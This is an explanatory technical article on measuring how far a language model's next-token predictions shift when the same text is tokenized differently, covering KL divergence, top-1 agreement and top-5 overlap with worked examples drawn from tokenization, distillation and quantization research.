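# Comparing a language model's next-token predictions on two near-identical prompts: KL divergence, top-1 agreement and top-5 overlap

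## The question and the three measures

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token, or piece of text, that could come next. KL divergence, top-1 agreement and top-5 overlap measure how closely two such sets of probabilities match. Researchers have used measures of this kind to compare a compressed model with its original, or a small model with the larger one it is trained to imitate, and more recently to compare one model's predictions on two versions of the same prompt. The two versions here contain exactly the same characters and differ only in how those characters are split into tokens.

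### Tokens and encodings

The pieces are called tokens. Each is a chunk of text, as short as a single character or as long as a word, with its own number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens before the model runs. Most current models use a byte-pair encoding tokenizer. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The tokenizer's builders break a large body of text into bytes, join the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token, add it to the vocabulary, and repeat. To encode a new text, the tokenizer breaks it into bytes and applies the same joins in the same order. The procedure is not random, so the same text always yields the same tokens. This usual encoding is called the canonical encoding, and a prompt encoded this way is the canonical input.

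The vocabulary allows many other encodings of the same text. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The canonical encoding of "the" is the single token 1169, but token 83 ("t") followed by token 258 ("he") decodes to the same three letters, and so does token 400 ("th") followed by token 68 ("e"). The string "Hello, world" has hundreds of encodings. A five-letter word such as "shown" can be split in four places, so it has at most sixteen encodings, and each additional letter doubles that maximum.

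The canonical encoding is also not always the one a person would guess. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Thing" into "T" and "hing", although "Th" and "ing" are both in its vocabulary. The safe way to check whether a token sequence is canonical is to decode it to text, encode the text again, and see whether the same tokens come back.

A split input has the same characters as the canonical input, but one word is cut into more tokens than the tokenizer would use. Vieira and colleagues point out that such a sequence never occurs in training, because the training text passes through the tokenizer first. The model still computes predictions for it, and the question is whether they match its predictions for the canonical input. The comparison is unusually clean because the wording, spelling and model stay fixed. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026)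 relies on the fact that when every encoding decodes to the identical string, any difference in the output comes from the segmentation alone.

The two inputs differ in length and in the numbers that enter the computation, so their outputs will differ at least slightly. The three measures quantify how much they differ.

### From logits to a next-token distribution

A forward pass is one run of the model over an input. The model looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token and sends these vectors through a stack of layers. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the standard architecture for them. In a left-to-right transformer, each position can use information from the positions before it. Meta's Llama-2-7B, the source of the main example below, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. After the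 last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

A logit can be any real number, and the logits do not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. For logits z, the probability of token i is

exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose, for illustration, that the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same result, because only the differences count. The outcome is the next-token distribution: a probability for every token in the vocabulary, with a total of 1. In what follows, p stands for the distribution after the canonical input and q for the distribution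 after the split one.

In the toy example, each token is about 2.72 times as likely as the one below it. That factor is e, the base of natural logarithms, and a probability ratio of e corresponds to one nat. The nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, as the bit is for base-2 logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. KL divergence is an average of log probability ratios, calculated here with natural logarithms, so its values are in nats.

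Software generates text by picking a token from the model's distribution, appending it to the input and running the model again. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, illustrate this with the prompt "The capital of France is", which the model continues first with "Paris" and then with a full stop. The three measures compare the probabilities at a single step, before the software picks a token. It therefore matters that those probabilities are unadjusted. Text-generation software often divides the logits by a "temperature", which flattens or sharpens the distribution, or discards unlikely tokens. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), a study of compressed models, sets the temperature to 1, which leaves the distribution unchanged, and keeps the full vocabulary.

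### The word "shown", cut in two places

Busigin and Pinter (2026) study how language models put a word back together from its pieces in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. They take English words that the tokenizer has a single token for, and run the model on each word both as that token and artificially split into smaller tokens. Only a start-of-sequence marker comes before the word. One of their examples for Llama-2-7B is "shown".

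| Input | Most likely next tokens | KL divergence | Top-1 agreement | Top-5 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shown (canonical) | "in" 21.1%, "on" 8.8%, "below" 8.2% | – | – | – |
| sh + own | "in" 19.6%, "on" 7.2%, "below" 7.2% | 0.06 | 1 | 0.80 |
| show + n | "ights" 4.1%, "roll" 3.2%, "eth" 2.7% | 4.51 | 0 | 0 |

KL divergence measures how much the entire next-token distribution changes, with most weight on the tokens that are likely after the canonical input. It is zero only when the two distributions are equal. It is 0.06 for sh + own, where the listed probabilities each moved by less than two percentage points, and 4.51 for show + n. Top-1 agreement records whether the most likely token is the same. That token is still "in" after sh + own, but changes to "ights" after show + n. Top-5 overlap is the share of the five most likely tokens that appear in both lists. It is four out of five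 for sh + own and zero for show + n. Busigin and Pinter do not state the base of their logarithms. Reading their values as nats follows the usual practice in machine-learning software. The base matters because Vieira and colleagues use base 2, and 4.51 nats would be 6.5 bits.

The continuations also suggest what went wrong. "Shown in", "shown on" and "shown below" are ordinary English, but "ights" makes sense only if the final "n" begins a new word, "nights", which is how Busigin and Pinter interpret it. They report the same pattern for "advanced". After ad + vanced, the model predicts continuations such as "technology", but after advance + d, it predicts "raft" and "iet", which turn the "d" into "draft" and "diet". In both words, the split that fails is the one a grammarian would prefer, with the stem whole and the ending separate.

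The distribution after show + n also differs in shape. The top three tokens after the canonical input have 38 per cent of the probability between them, while the top three after show + n have only 10 per cent, because the model now spreads its probability thinly over many tokens. Top-1 agreement would be 0 both here and if the model had switched from one confident prediction to another.

"Shown" is an extreme example, however. Busigin and Pinter took it and four other words from those with the largest gap between their best and worst split. It illustrates how far apart two splits of one word can be, but doesn't indicate how often a split goes wrong.

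### Why predictions as well as internal states

Another way to check whether a model treats two inputs alike is to compare its internal vectors, which Busigin and Pinter do first. Their main measure, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between the model's vector for the last piece of the split word and its vector for the same word as one token. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They take both vectors late in the network, at layer 30 in Llama-2-7B, where layers are numbered 0 to 31. Canonicity is 0.96 for sh + own and 0.29 for show + n.

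In this example the internal measure and the predictions agree, but they need not always do so. A low canonicity shows only that the model has arrived at a different internal state from the one it reaches for the single token, not that the state is worse. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that a split input could in principle support coherent further computation "through a different geometry", and that their measure would still score it as a partial failure. One more layer and the final matrix lie between the vectors they compare and the logits. If two vectors differ mainly in directions that have little effect on the logits, the resulting probabilities will be nearly the same. A small difference between vectors can also change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks first.

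Cosine similarities are also hard to compare across models, because they spread out much more in some models than in others. When Busigin and Pinter paired successful and failed splits for their experiments, they calibrated the minimum gap in canonicity to each model, requiring at least 0.30 for Llama-2-7B but only 0.05 for GPT-Neo 1.3B. A gap of 0.10 therefore has no fixed meaning across models. Probabilities have a more definite meaning. If a token has probability 0.2, the model will produce it a fifth of the time when sampled without adjustment.

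In the 2026 paper, the three measures of prediction served to check that canonicity tracked something in the model's behaviour. They cannot replace canonicity altogether, because later positions in a text draw on the internal states at earlier ones, and two states that give the same next token might still differ in a way that matters a sentence later.

### Two models on one prompt, one model on two prompts

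Two of the three measures have a longer history in knowledge distillation, the training of a small "student" network to imitate a larger or more accurate "teacher". *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) examines whether students really imitate their teachers. Accuracy cannot settle this, because two equally accurate networks can make different mistakes. The paper therefore defines average top-1 agreement, the share of test inputs on which student and teacher rank the same label first, and average predictive KL, the mean KL divergence from the teacher's distribution to the student's.

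The results justified the distinction. With a small network and images of handwritten digits, student and teacher agreed on over 99 per cent of test inputs. With a larger network and harder images in a hundred classes, agreement was far lower, even though the student shared the teacher's architecture and could in principle have matched it exactly. In that experiment, the students that matched the teacher more closely were less accurate.

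Stanton and colleagues also warned that a higher agreement rate doesn't show that one model has learned from another, a point that applies well beyond distillation. Take three unrelated models with accuracies of 55, 75 and 95 per cent. The weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60 per cent of inputs, while the middle one and the strongest must agree on at least 70 per cent, because both are usually right. Stanton and colleagues therefore also compared the teacher with a student of a different, independent teacher. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) built a larger study around controls of this sort in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, using both top-1 agreement and Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence.

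The pair of measures is now also common in work on compression. Quantization makes a model smaller by storing its weights with fewer bits, which may change its behaviour. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) compares 28 quantized versions of one model and 41 of another with their 16-bit originals, using KL divergence as the main measure and top-1 agreement as one of the alternatives. Its authors are affiliated with ByteShape, which publishes quantized models. *Accuracy is Not Enough* makes the same kind of comparison with Jensen-Shannon divergence and total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions.

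Busigin and Pinter also use KL divergence and top-1 agreement, and they add top-5 overlap. They do not cite the 2021 distillation paper, so the shared measures don't show that they drew on it. In distillation and compression, two models receive the same prompt, so any difference between the distributions is due to the models. The split-word experiments instead give one model two prompts, so any difference is due to the input. The same formulas work in both cases because they require only two distributions over the same vocabulary.

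The change does affect what a number means. Nikolić and colleagues place quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with a KL divergence of up to 0.064 in the group nearest the original. Their figure is an average over the many positions of a running text, while the similar 0.06 for sh + own comes from a single prediction after an isolated word. Two models that receive the same tokens can be compared at every position. A split word has more tokens than the canonical one, so the positions no longer line up, and whoever makes the comparison has to choose which predictions to compare.

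## Choosing the prompt pairs and the position to compare

Before choosing a position, the experimenter has to decide what may differ between the two prompts. In some experiments, researchers have changed only how the text is split into tokens. In others, they have changed the formatting, added typing errors or reworded the prompt. A large difference in the predictions may be right after rewording, but the text gives no reason for one when only the token split has changed.

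### The kind of pair

In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) use "retokenization" to mean replacing a prompt's canonical encoding with another valid one, such as "prob" + "able" for "probable". It is the cleanest available change because it keeps the wording, syntax and surface form fixed.

A typing error is harder to interpret because it usually moves the token boundaries but also changes the letters and sometimes the meaning. Jain and colleagues used typos as a control on programming problems and found that typos and retokenization had different effects. They attribute the difference largely to the altered text. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) measured how far several kinds of change moved a model's internal vectors. In Qwen1.5-4B, typos moved them furthest, followed by formatting changes such as an extra space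 or a flipped capital, and then by paraphrases that replaced one to three words. Liu and Chu explain this order by the token boundaries, since typos break up the most tokens and paraphrases leave most of them intact. The altered text and the moved boundaries may both contribute, and a typo alone cannot separate their effects.

Formatting changes can alter a model's answer. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, give an example in which changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in a multiple-choice prompt switches the model from the correct option to a wrong one. Capitalizing a heading doesn't justify a different answer, but it does make further capitals more likely, so some change in the next-token distribution is reasonable.

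Paraphrasing a prompt almost always changes the next-token distribution. For example, "The capital of France is" and "The French capital is called" both lead to "Paris", but "located" or "one" could also follow the first prompt and would be very unlikely after the second. A good model should therefore give different distributions. Sometimes the difference between distributions is what a researcher wants to measure. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the next-token distribution after a prompt with information about the user's identity to the one after a neutral prompt, to find out how much the identity matters.

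Two papers from 2026 define sensitivity to such changes in terms of the model's probabilities. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, define the distributional sensitivity of an input x as

S(x) = E[D(p(·|x) ‖ p(·|x′))],

where x′ is a randomly altered version of x, D is a divergence such as KL, and E is the average over the alterations. If sh + own and show + n were the only splits of "shown", and equally likely, its sensitivity would be the average of 0.06 and 4.51, or about 2.3. The worst case would be 4.51. Hiremath and Hiremath prefer the average because it describes typical behaviour and a sample is enough to estimate it. They call an alteration semantics-preserving if it leaves the possible interpretations of the input about as likely as before. Retokenization meets this condition by construction, while for a paraphrase somebody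 has to judge.

Liu and Chu use a narrower definition, the change in the log-probability of one chosen token, normally the correct answer. When sh + own replaces "shown", the log-probability of "in" as the next token changes by log(0.196/0.211), or about −0.07 nats. After show + n, "in" is no longer among the top three, so its probability is at most 2.7 per cent and its log-probability has fallen by at least 2 nats. Liu and Chu acknowledge that this leaves out the rest of the distribution. Their definition suits questions with a known answer better than isolated words, where many continuations are acceptable.

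### From a word list to a set of pairs

Busigin and Pinter merge three public lists of English words, convert them to lower case and remove duplicates, which leaves 338,850 candidates. They then keep only the words that the model's tokenizer encodes as a single token. This leaves 8,933 words for Llama-2-7B, 7,521 for models that use GPT-2's tokenizer, and 28,006 for Google's Gemma-2-2B. The experimenter has to repeat this step for each tokenizer. Qin and colleagues note, for example, that Llama-2-7B's tokenizer splits "Elements" into two tokens, while Qwen3-8B's encodes it as one.

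The experimenter then tries every cut in each word and keeps those where both pieces are in the vocabulary. In many vocabularies, the space before a word is part of the word's first token, so the first piece must keep that space and the second must not add another. Otherwise the two inputs will not decode to the same text. The experimenter must give the model the pieces as token numbers, because the tokenizer would turn the word's text back into the single token.

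Busigin and Pinter then run both inputs and compare the next-token distributions at the last token of each.

The filter checks that a listed string is a single token, but not that it is a complete word. Their table lists "corpor" beside "shown", although "corpor" is a single token for Llama-2-7B and not an English word. The model continues it with "ate" 82.9 per cent of the time. The comparison for "corpor" therefore tests whether the model can finish a word, rather than what it predicts after one, as it does for "shown". A dictionary check would separate the two cases.

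A split can have more than two pieces. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* samples encodings of a whole string from a graph, which has a node for each position in the string and an arrow between two nodes wherever a token matches the text between them. Each path from the first node to the last is one encoding, and every encoding is equally likely to be sampled.

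Sampling a word's encodings with equal probability favours those with many pieces. If every fragment of a five-letter word were a token, the word would have one encoding with a single piece, four with two, six with three, four with four and one with five. Only four of the fifteen splits would have two pieces. Zheng and colleagues found that models become less robust as an encoding departs further from the canonical one. A study of random encodings therefore changes the input by a different amount than a study of two-piece splits, and their averages aren't directly comparable.

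### Matching positions by text

Since a split adds a token, the experimenter has to match the two inputs by text rather than by position number. The table below shows the matching for "The results are shown in", with "shown" split into sh + own, assuming that each of the other words is one token and the start marker is at position 0.

| Text so far | Position in canonical input | Position in split input |
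|---|---|---|
| The results are | 3 | 3 |
| The results are sh | – | 4 |
| The results are shown | 4 | 5 |
| The results are shown in | 5 | 6 |

Canonical position 4 matches split position 5, because the text so far is the same at both. Comparing position 4 in both prompts would compare the prediction after "shown" with the prediction after "sh", and the difference would be large even for a model that handled the split perfectly. The split position after "sh" has no matching position in the canonical prompt.

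Later positions can be paired across the two prompts. The distributions after "shown" show the immediate effect of the split, while those after "in" show whether any effect remains after another ordinary token. A study should report the two separately, because an average over the whole sentence could hide a large effect at one position among many small ones. Predictions at positions before the split word should be identical, apart from numerical error, because a left-to-right model has received the same tokens in both prompts up to that point.

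This method doesn't work for two paraphrases, because they have no stretch of text in common up to the relevant point. The usual choice is to compare predictions at the end of the prompt, where the model's response begins, as both the personalization paper and Liu and Chu do. It helps if both prompts end with the same cue, such as "Answer:", so that the same kind of token should come next.

### A word alone and a word in a sentence

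Giving the model only a start marker and one word removes the influence of any particular sentence, but the input is unusual because few texts begin with a word like "shown".

Busigin and Pinter also placed their split words in sentences from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and recalculated canonicity for each combination of word and sentence. They report KL divergence, top-1 agreement and top-5 overlap only for isolated words, so their evidence on whether those results carry over to sentences is indirect. They used the internal vectors of isolated words to derive a simple score that separates the splits with the highest canonicity from those with the lowest. At layer 2 of Llama-2-7B, the score ranked a high-canonicity split above a low-canonicity one 91 per cent of the time for new words in sentences, compared with 94 per cent for isolated words and 50 per cent expected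 by chance.

This suggests that the model begins to join the pieces in much the same way in both settings. It is weaker evidence about the final predictions, because the score from isolated words became less accurate in deeper layers, where information from the rest of the sentence builds up.

A sentence can also make the predictions agree even if the model hasn't recognised the split word. After "The results are shown in the table", the next token is probably a full stop or "below", and the model could predict either without having put "table" together correctly. High agreement in a predictable sentence is therefore weak evidence that the model has recognised the word. The same agreement is stronger evidence when only a start marker comes before the word, because the model has no other text to predict from.

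### Words without a single-token form

The single-token requirement excludes most rare words, technical terms and names. Busigin and Pinter say these are arguably the words for which joining the pieces matters most. Their results come from words common enough to have their own token and may not hold for rarer words.

The three measures of prediction are less restrictive than this design because they require only two encodings of the same text, and the canonical one may have several tokens. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* compares the canonical encoding of any string with alternatives. For a name that the tokenizer normally splits into three tokens, p would be the distribution after those three tokens and q the distribution after a different split.

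Using the name instead of "shown" makes the test weaker. The reference prediction for "shown" comes from a token that stands for the whole word, but for the name the model has to combine several tokens even in the reference, and it may fail there too. A low KL divergence would then mean only that both encodings lead to the same prediction, whether or not that prediction is good. The canonical encoding is still a reasonable reference because it is the one the model saw in training. If the experimenter compares two non-canonical encodings, this reason applies to neither, and a symmetric measure such as Jensen-Shannon divergence is the more natural choice.

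### Whether the two distributions ought to be equal

The distributions p and q can differ even when the two prompts contain the same characters. A model that predicted from characters would make the same predictions for both prompts. A token-based model instead learns which token follows a sequence of tokens, and its training text contains only canonical sequences.

*Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (Phan, Amos and colleagues, 2025) shows that an ideal token-based model, one that matches the tokenized text exactly, gives every non-canonical sequence a probability of zero. The probability of a next token is the probability of the longer sequence divided by that of the shorter one. After a split input, this is zero divided by zero, so the ideal model's prediction is undefined. A real model still produces a prediction, but the training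 data do not determine what it should be.

The second difficulty is that a token boundary can itself carry information about what comes next. Phan and colleagues demonstrate this with a text made of only two letters, A and B, in which each letter depends only on the one before. Suppose that A is followed by another A 70 per cent of the time and by B 30 per cent of the time. The vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and AA, and the tokenizer joins two neighbouring As whenever it can. It encodes AABABAA as AA, B, A, B, AA. (The 70 per cent is chosen for illustration, as Phan and colleagues leave it as a variable.)

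| Last token | Next token AA | Next token A | Next token B | Next letter is A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 49% | 21% | 30% | 70% |
| A | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

After the token AA, the next letter is A with the expected probability of 70 per cent. This is the sum of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 for two more As, which form the token AA, and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for a single A followed by a B. After the token A, the next letter is always B, even though either letter can follow an A in the text. If the next letter had been A, the tokenizer would have joined the two into AA.

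Phan and colleagues call this tokenization bias, meaning that the probability of the next byte given the text differs from its probability given the text's canonical encoding. If the token AA is split into A + A, the text doesn't change, so the next letter should still be A 70 per cent of the time. But a model that relied on its last token would predict B with certainty. That prediction would follow correctly from all its training data but be wrong about the letters.

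Real prompts can run into the same problem. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) gives the example of "Hello wor". A person expects "ld" next, but the tokenizer would normally encode "Hello world" without a boundary after "wor". In *Are you going to finish that?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested natural prompts that end partway through a token. Leading models gave the correct continuation about a thousand times less probability than when the researchers moved the end of the prompt back to a token boundary. Larger models were no better and often worse. In Chinese, which has no spaces between words, up to a quarter of word boundaries fall inside a token, so even a prompt that ends with a complete word can be affected.

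The canonical input can therefore be a poor reference. The experimenter can check this by appending a likely continuation to the prompt, encoding the whole text and seeing whether a token still ends where the prompt ended. That point doesn't have to be the end of a word. For example, the model continues "corpor" confidently, presumably because the tokenizer encodes "corporate" as "corpor" + "ate".

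Phan and colleagues also offer a remedy, which is to calculate the probability of the next byte from all the valid encodings that cover the text. This doesn't help with split words, because the method discards non-canonical encodings. It therefore gives one answer for each text and removes the difference the comparison is supposed to measure.

Even so, p and q are sometimes close. Jain and colleagues followed OLMo-2-7B, an open model, through its training and measured how far retokenization moved its internal vector at the end of a prompt. In most layers the shift became much smaller during training but never disappeared, so the model had partly learned to treat different encodings alike without being trained to.

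Later training can also affect how a model handles non-canonical text. Zheng and colleagues found that models respond to such text as though it contained misspellings. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, tend to imitate the supposed errors, while models trained to follow instructions answer fluently. A base model's odd continuation after a split word may therefore be a reasonable guess about how a badly spelled text goes on. Equal predictions are a useful standard because people care about the text and not its encoding, but a KL divergence above zero measures sensitivity to segmentation and isn't by itself proof of an error.

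### Which models allow the comparison

With open weights, experimenters can supply token IDs directly and obtain the logit of every vocabulary token at every position. They can then compute all three measures for any kind of prompt pair.

Commercial interfaces return much less of the next-token distribution. OpenAI's chat interface can return the log-probability of each token in the response and of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at that position. According to OpenAI's reference page, *Create chat completion*, support for individual settings differs between models, especially newer reasoning models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one user reported that a request for 20 log-probabilities worked on GPT-5.4 but failed on GPT-5.4-mini, even with reasoning effort set to "none". A test request to the exact model can confirm support before anyone designs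 a study around it.

If an interface returns only the 20 most likely tokens after each prompt, that is enough to compute top-1 agreement and top-5 overlap, but it gives only part of the KL divergence. In the high-divergence cases inspected in the personalization paper, 20 tokens accounted for over 90 per cent of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Those may not be the 20 most likely tokens after either prompt, so the tokens an interface returns could account for less.

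Comparing split words requires a model that accepts token numbers and returns the prediction at the end of the word. An interface that accepts only text applies its own tokenizer, so the user cannot submit sh + own in place of "shown". A chat interface also reports probabilities only for the response, not for the token that would follow a word inside the prompt. Such interfaces are still suitable for comparing formatting changes and paraphrases at the start of the response.

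## KL divergence: how far the whole distribution moved

For the next-token distributions p (canonical input) and q (split input), KL divergence is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where i runs over every token. The ratio pᵢ/qᵢ is how many times as likely token i is after the canonical input as after the split one. Its logarithm is positive for a token that has become less likely, negative for one that has become more likely, and zero for one that has stayed the same. The pᵢ in front is a weight, so the sum is the average log ratio over tokens drawn from p.

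Take a vocabulary of three tokens, with p = (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and q = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01).

| Token | p | q | log(p/q) | p × log(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.98 | −0.67 | −0.34 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.01 | 3.89 | 1.91 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 1.57 nats. Token B has the large positive term because its probability fell from almost equal to A's to nearly zero. A's term is negative because its probability rose, but the negative terms can never outweigh the positive ones, so KL is never below zero.

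The surprise at a token is minus the logarithm of its probability, so a token of probability 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6 nats. When tokens are drawn from p, predicting them with q instead of p raises the average surprise by the KL divergence, 1.57 nats. Since exp(1.57) is about 4.8, q gives the drawn token a probability 4.8 times lower than p does, on a geometric average. Assuming that Busigin and Pinter also average over the canonical distribution, the factor is 1.06 for sh + own and about 90 for show + n.

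### The two directions

Exchanging p and q gives a different number. In the example,

KL(q ‖ p) = 0.98 log(0.98/0.50) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.49) + 0 = 0.66 − 0.04 = 0.62 nats.

The average is now over tokens drawn from q. Token B makes up 1% of draws instead of 50%, so the large drop in its probability barely affects the average. Almost all of the value comes from A, whose probability has roughly doubled.

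KL(p ‖ q) therefore shows whether the model, given the split input, still gives reasonable probability to the continuations it would have produced after the canonical input. It is large when a likely continuation becomes very unlikely. KL(q ‖ p) shows whether the continuations the model now produces were plausible after the canonical input, and it is large when the split input makes very unlikely continuations likely.

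The direction of the KL divergence matters most when a split makes the model produce something odd. If the canonical input gives (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and the split gives (0.50, 0.49, 0.01), nearly half the tokens sampled after the split would be B, which the canonical input made very unlikely. Yet KL(p ‖ q) would be only 0.62, while KL(q ‖ p) would be 1.57. An experimenter who is mainly worried about strange continuations should report both.

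The usual choice is to average over the reference. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, does so to study how compression disturbs the original model's own decisions. Nikolić and colleagues give a similar reason, that this direction penalises a compressed model where the original places its probability. For split words, the reference is the encoding the model saw in training, so averaging over it also has the practical advantage of judging every split of "shown" with the same weights. In the other direction, the weights would differ for each split.

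### The same quantity in logits

Since a model produces logits first, it helps to know how a change in logits turns into KL. Let zᵢ be the logit of token i after the canonical input, and zᵢ + Dᵢ its logit after the split. The softmax gives

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Z and qᵢ = exp(zᵢ + Dᵢ) / Z′,

where Z and Z′ are the sums that make the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing one by the other and taking logarithms leaves

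log(pᵢ / qᵢ) = log(Z′ / Z) − Dᵢ.

The ratio Z′/Z is Σᵢ exp(zᵢ) exp(Dᵢ) / Z, which is the average of exp(D) under p. Averaging both sides under p then gives

KL(p ‖ q) = log E_p[exp D] − E_p[D].

If D is the same constant c for every token, this is c − c = 0, as it should be, since the softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

For small D, expanding the first term gives E_p[D] plus half the variance of D, plus smaller terms. The averages cancel, and

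KL(p ‖ q) ≈ ½ Var_p(D).

So for small changes, KL measures how unevenly the logits moved, giving most weight to the tokens that were already likely. A KL of 0.06, as for sh + own, corresponds to a variance of 0.12 in the logit changes, or a standard deviation of about 0.35. Because variance depends on squared changes, doubling all the logit changes makes KL about four times as large. The square-root relation between KL and flips, covered in a later section, also comes from this.

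Felicio tested a version of the approximation, written for a model's weights instead of its logits, by adding random noise to the weights. Below 0.25 nats, the prediction was off by at most 15 per cent. Above 2 nats, the measured KL was typically 1.4 times the predicted one. The approximation is therefore unreliable for a value like the 4.51 nats of show + n. It can also fail when the KL is low, because the logit of a single token may have changed a lot.

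A rare token shows this well. Suppose that a token has probability 0.001 and that only its logit changes. If the logit falls by 5, the exact formula gives

log(0.999 + 0.001 × exp(−5)) + 0.005 ≈ 0.004 nats.

If it rises by 5, the result is

log(0.999 + 0.001 × exp(5)) − 0.005 ≈ 0.13 nats,

more than thirty times as much. Half the variance would be about 0.012 in both cases, three times too high for the fall and ten times too low for the rise.

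The asymmetry arises because a rare token that becomes rarer barely changes the other tokens' probabilities, while the rise takes the token from 0.1 per cent to about 13 per cent at the expense of all the others. Rare tokens therefore contribute little to KL(p ‖ q) unless they rise a lot, and even then their effect is fairly small. KL(q ‖ p) for the same rise is 0.51 nats, because it weights the token's log-ratio by its new probability of about 13 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

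### What a single value leaves out

KL has no upper limit. In the three-token example, if B's probability after the split were 0.0001 instead of 0.01, with the difference going to A, only about one sampled token in a hundred would change, but KL(p ‖ q) would rise from 1.57 to 3.82 nats. A few such cases can dominate an average over many words. Because there is no upper limit, a value can be judged large or small only by comparison with other values. When Felicio rounded the weights of language models to fewer and fewer bits, the median KL from the original was 0.0009 nats at 8 bits per weight, 0.108 at 4 bits and 0.340 at 3 bits. At 2 bits, where the models had largely broken down, it reached 8 to 18. These figures are averages over running text, so they are only a rough guide for split words.

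Nor does the value tell which tokens changed. The individual terms pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) are an awkward guide because some are negative. A tidier breakdown uses

pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ) − pᵢ + qᵢ.

These terms are never negative, and they also add up to KL because p and q each sum to 1. In the example, they are 0.14 for A, 1.43 for B and 0 for C. Listing the tokens with the largest terms is a quick way to see what makes a KL value high.

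In this breakdown, a token that became more likely adds at most the probability it gained, so all such tokens together add less than 1 nat. For show + n, the failure is visible in new continuations such as "ights", but at least 3.5 of the 4.51 nats must come from tokens that became less likely.

KL also doesn't reflect what the words mean. Suppose the canonical input gives "big" a probability of 0.6, "large" 0.1 and "small" 0.1, with the rest spread over other words. If the split swaps the probabilities of "big" and "large", the meaning barely changes and KL is 0.5 × log 6, or 0.90 nats. If it swaps "big" and "small" instead, KL is the same, even though the meaning is reversed.

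One remedy is to merge tokens that are equivalent for the task and compute KL between the merged distributions. With "big" and "large" merged, the harmless exchange gives a KL of 0, and the exchange with "small" gives 0.70. Someone has to decide which tokens to merge, and that decision may depend on the context.

The second value fell from 0.90 to 0.70, and merging can never make it rise. *Accuracy is Not Enough* proves this for Jensen-Shannon divergence, and the central step of the proof applies to KL as well. It rests on the log-sum inequality. For positive numbers x and y,

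(Σx) log(Σx / Σy) ≤ Σ x log(x / y).

The left side is the term for a merged item, and the right side is the sum of the terms it replaces. Merging the whole vocabulary into one item makes the left side log(1/1) = 0, so KL is never negative.

Finally, KL doesn't distinguish a change for the better from a change for the worse, which limits how well it can predict a model's answers. *Displacement Is Not Direction*, by Nikolić and colleagues, refers to this limitation in its title.

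### Keeping only the most likely tokens

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and storing a probability for every token can take a lot of space. The vocabulary of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 248,320 tokens, and Nikolić and colleagues calculate that one full distribution takes up about 485 kilobytes. The 60 most likely tokens take up 480 bytes. Over a million positions, the full distributions would take up roughly 500 gigabytes, and the top 60 tokens less than half a gigabyte.

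A study of isolated split words rarely needs to truncate the distributions. Each input has only one position to compare, so the program can calculate KL while both distributions are in memory and then discard them. Truncation becomes necessary for long texts, or when an interface returns only the most likely tokens.

Felicio keeps the 64 most likely tokens under p and merges everything else into one item, the tail:

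Σ_(i in top 64) pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ) + p_tail log(p_tail / q_tail).

Here p_tail and q_tail are the probabilities left over after the same 64 tokens. The method requires q's probability for each of those tokens, whatever its rank under q. By the log-sum inequality, the result never exceeds the KL over the full vocabulary. To measure the gap, Felicio computed the full KL at 4,096 positions in each of 1,312 comparisons. The ratio of the full value to the truncated one had a median of 1.003 and a 95th percentile of 1.11.

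That loss may be larger for split words. The method leaves out p_tail multiplied by the KL divergence within the tail. In compressed models this is usually small because the tail keeps roughly its old shape, but a failed split can rearrange the tail thoroughly. If the tail held 5 per cent of the canonical probability and had an internal KL of 4 nats, the truncated figure would be 0.2 nats too low. That error is small relative to a figure of 4.51 nats but larger than a figure of 0.06.

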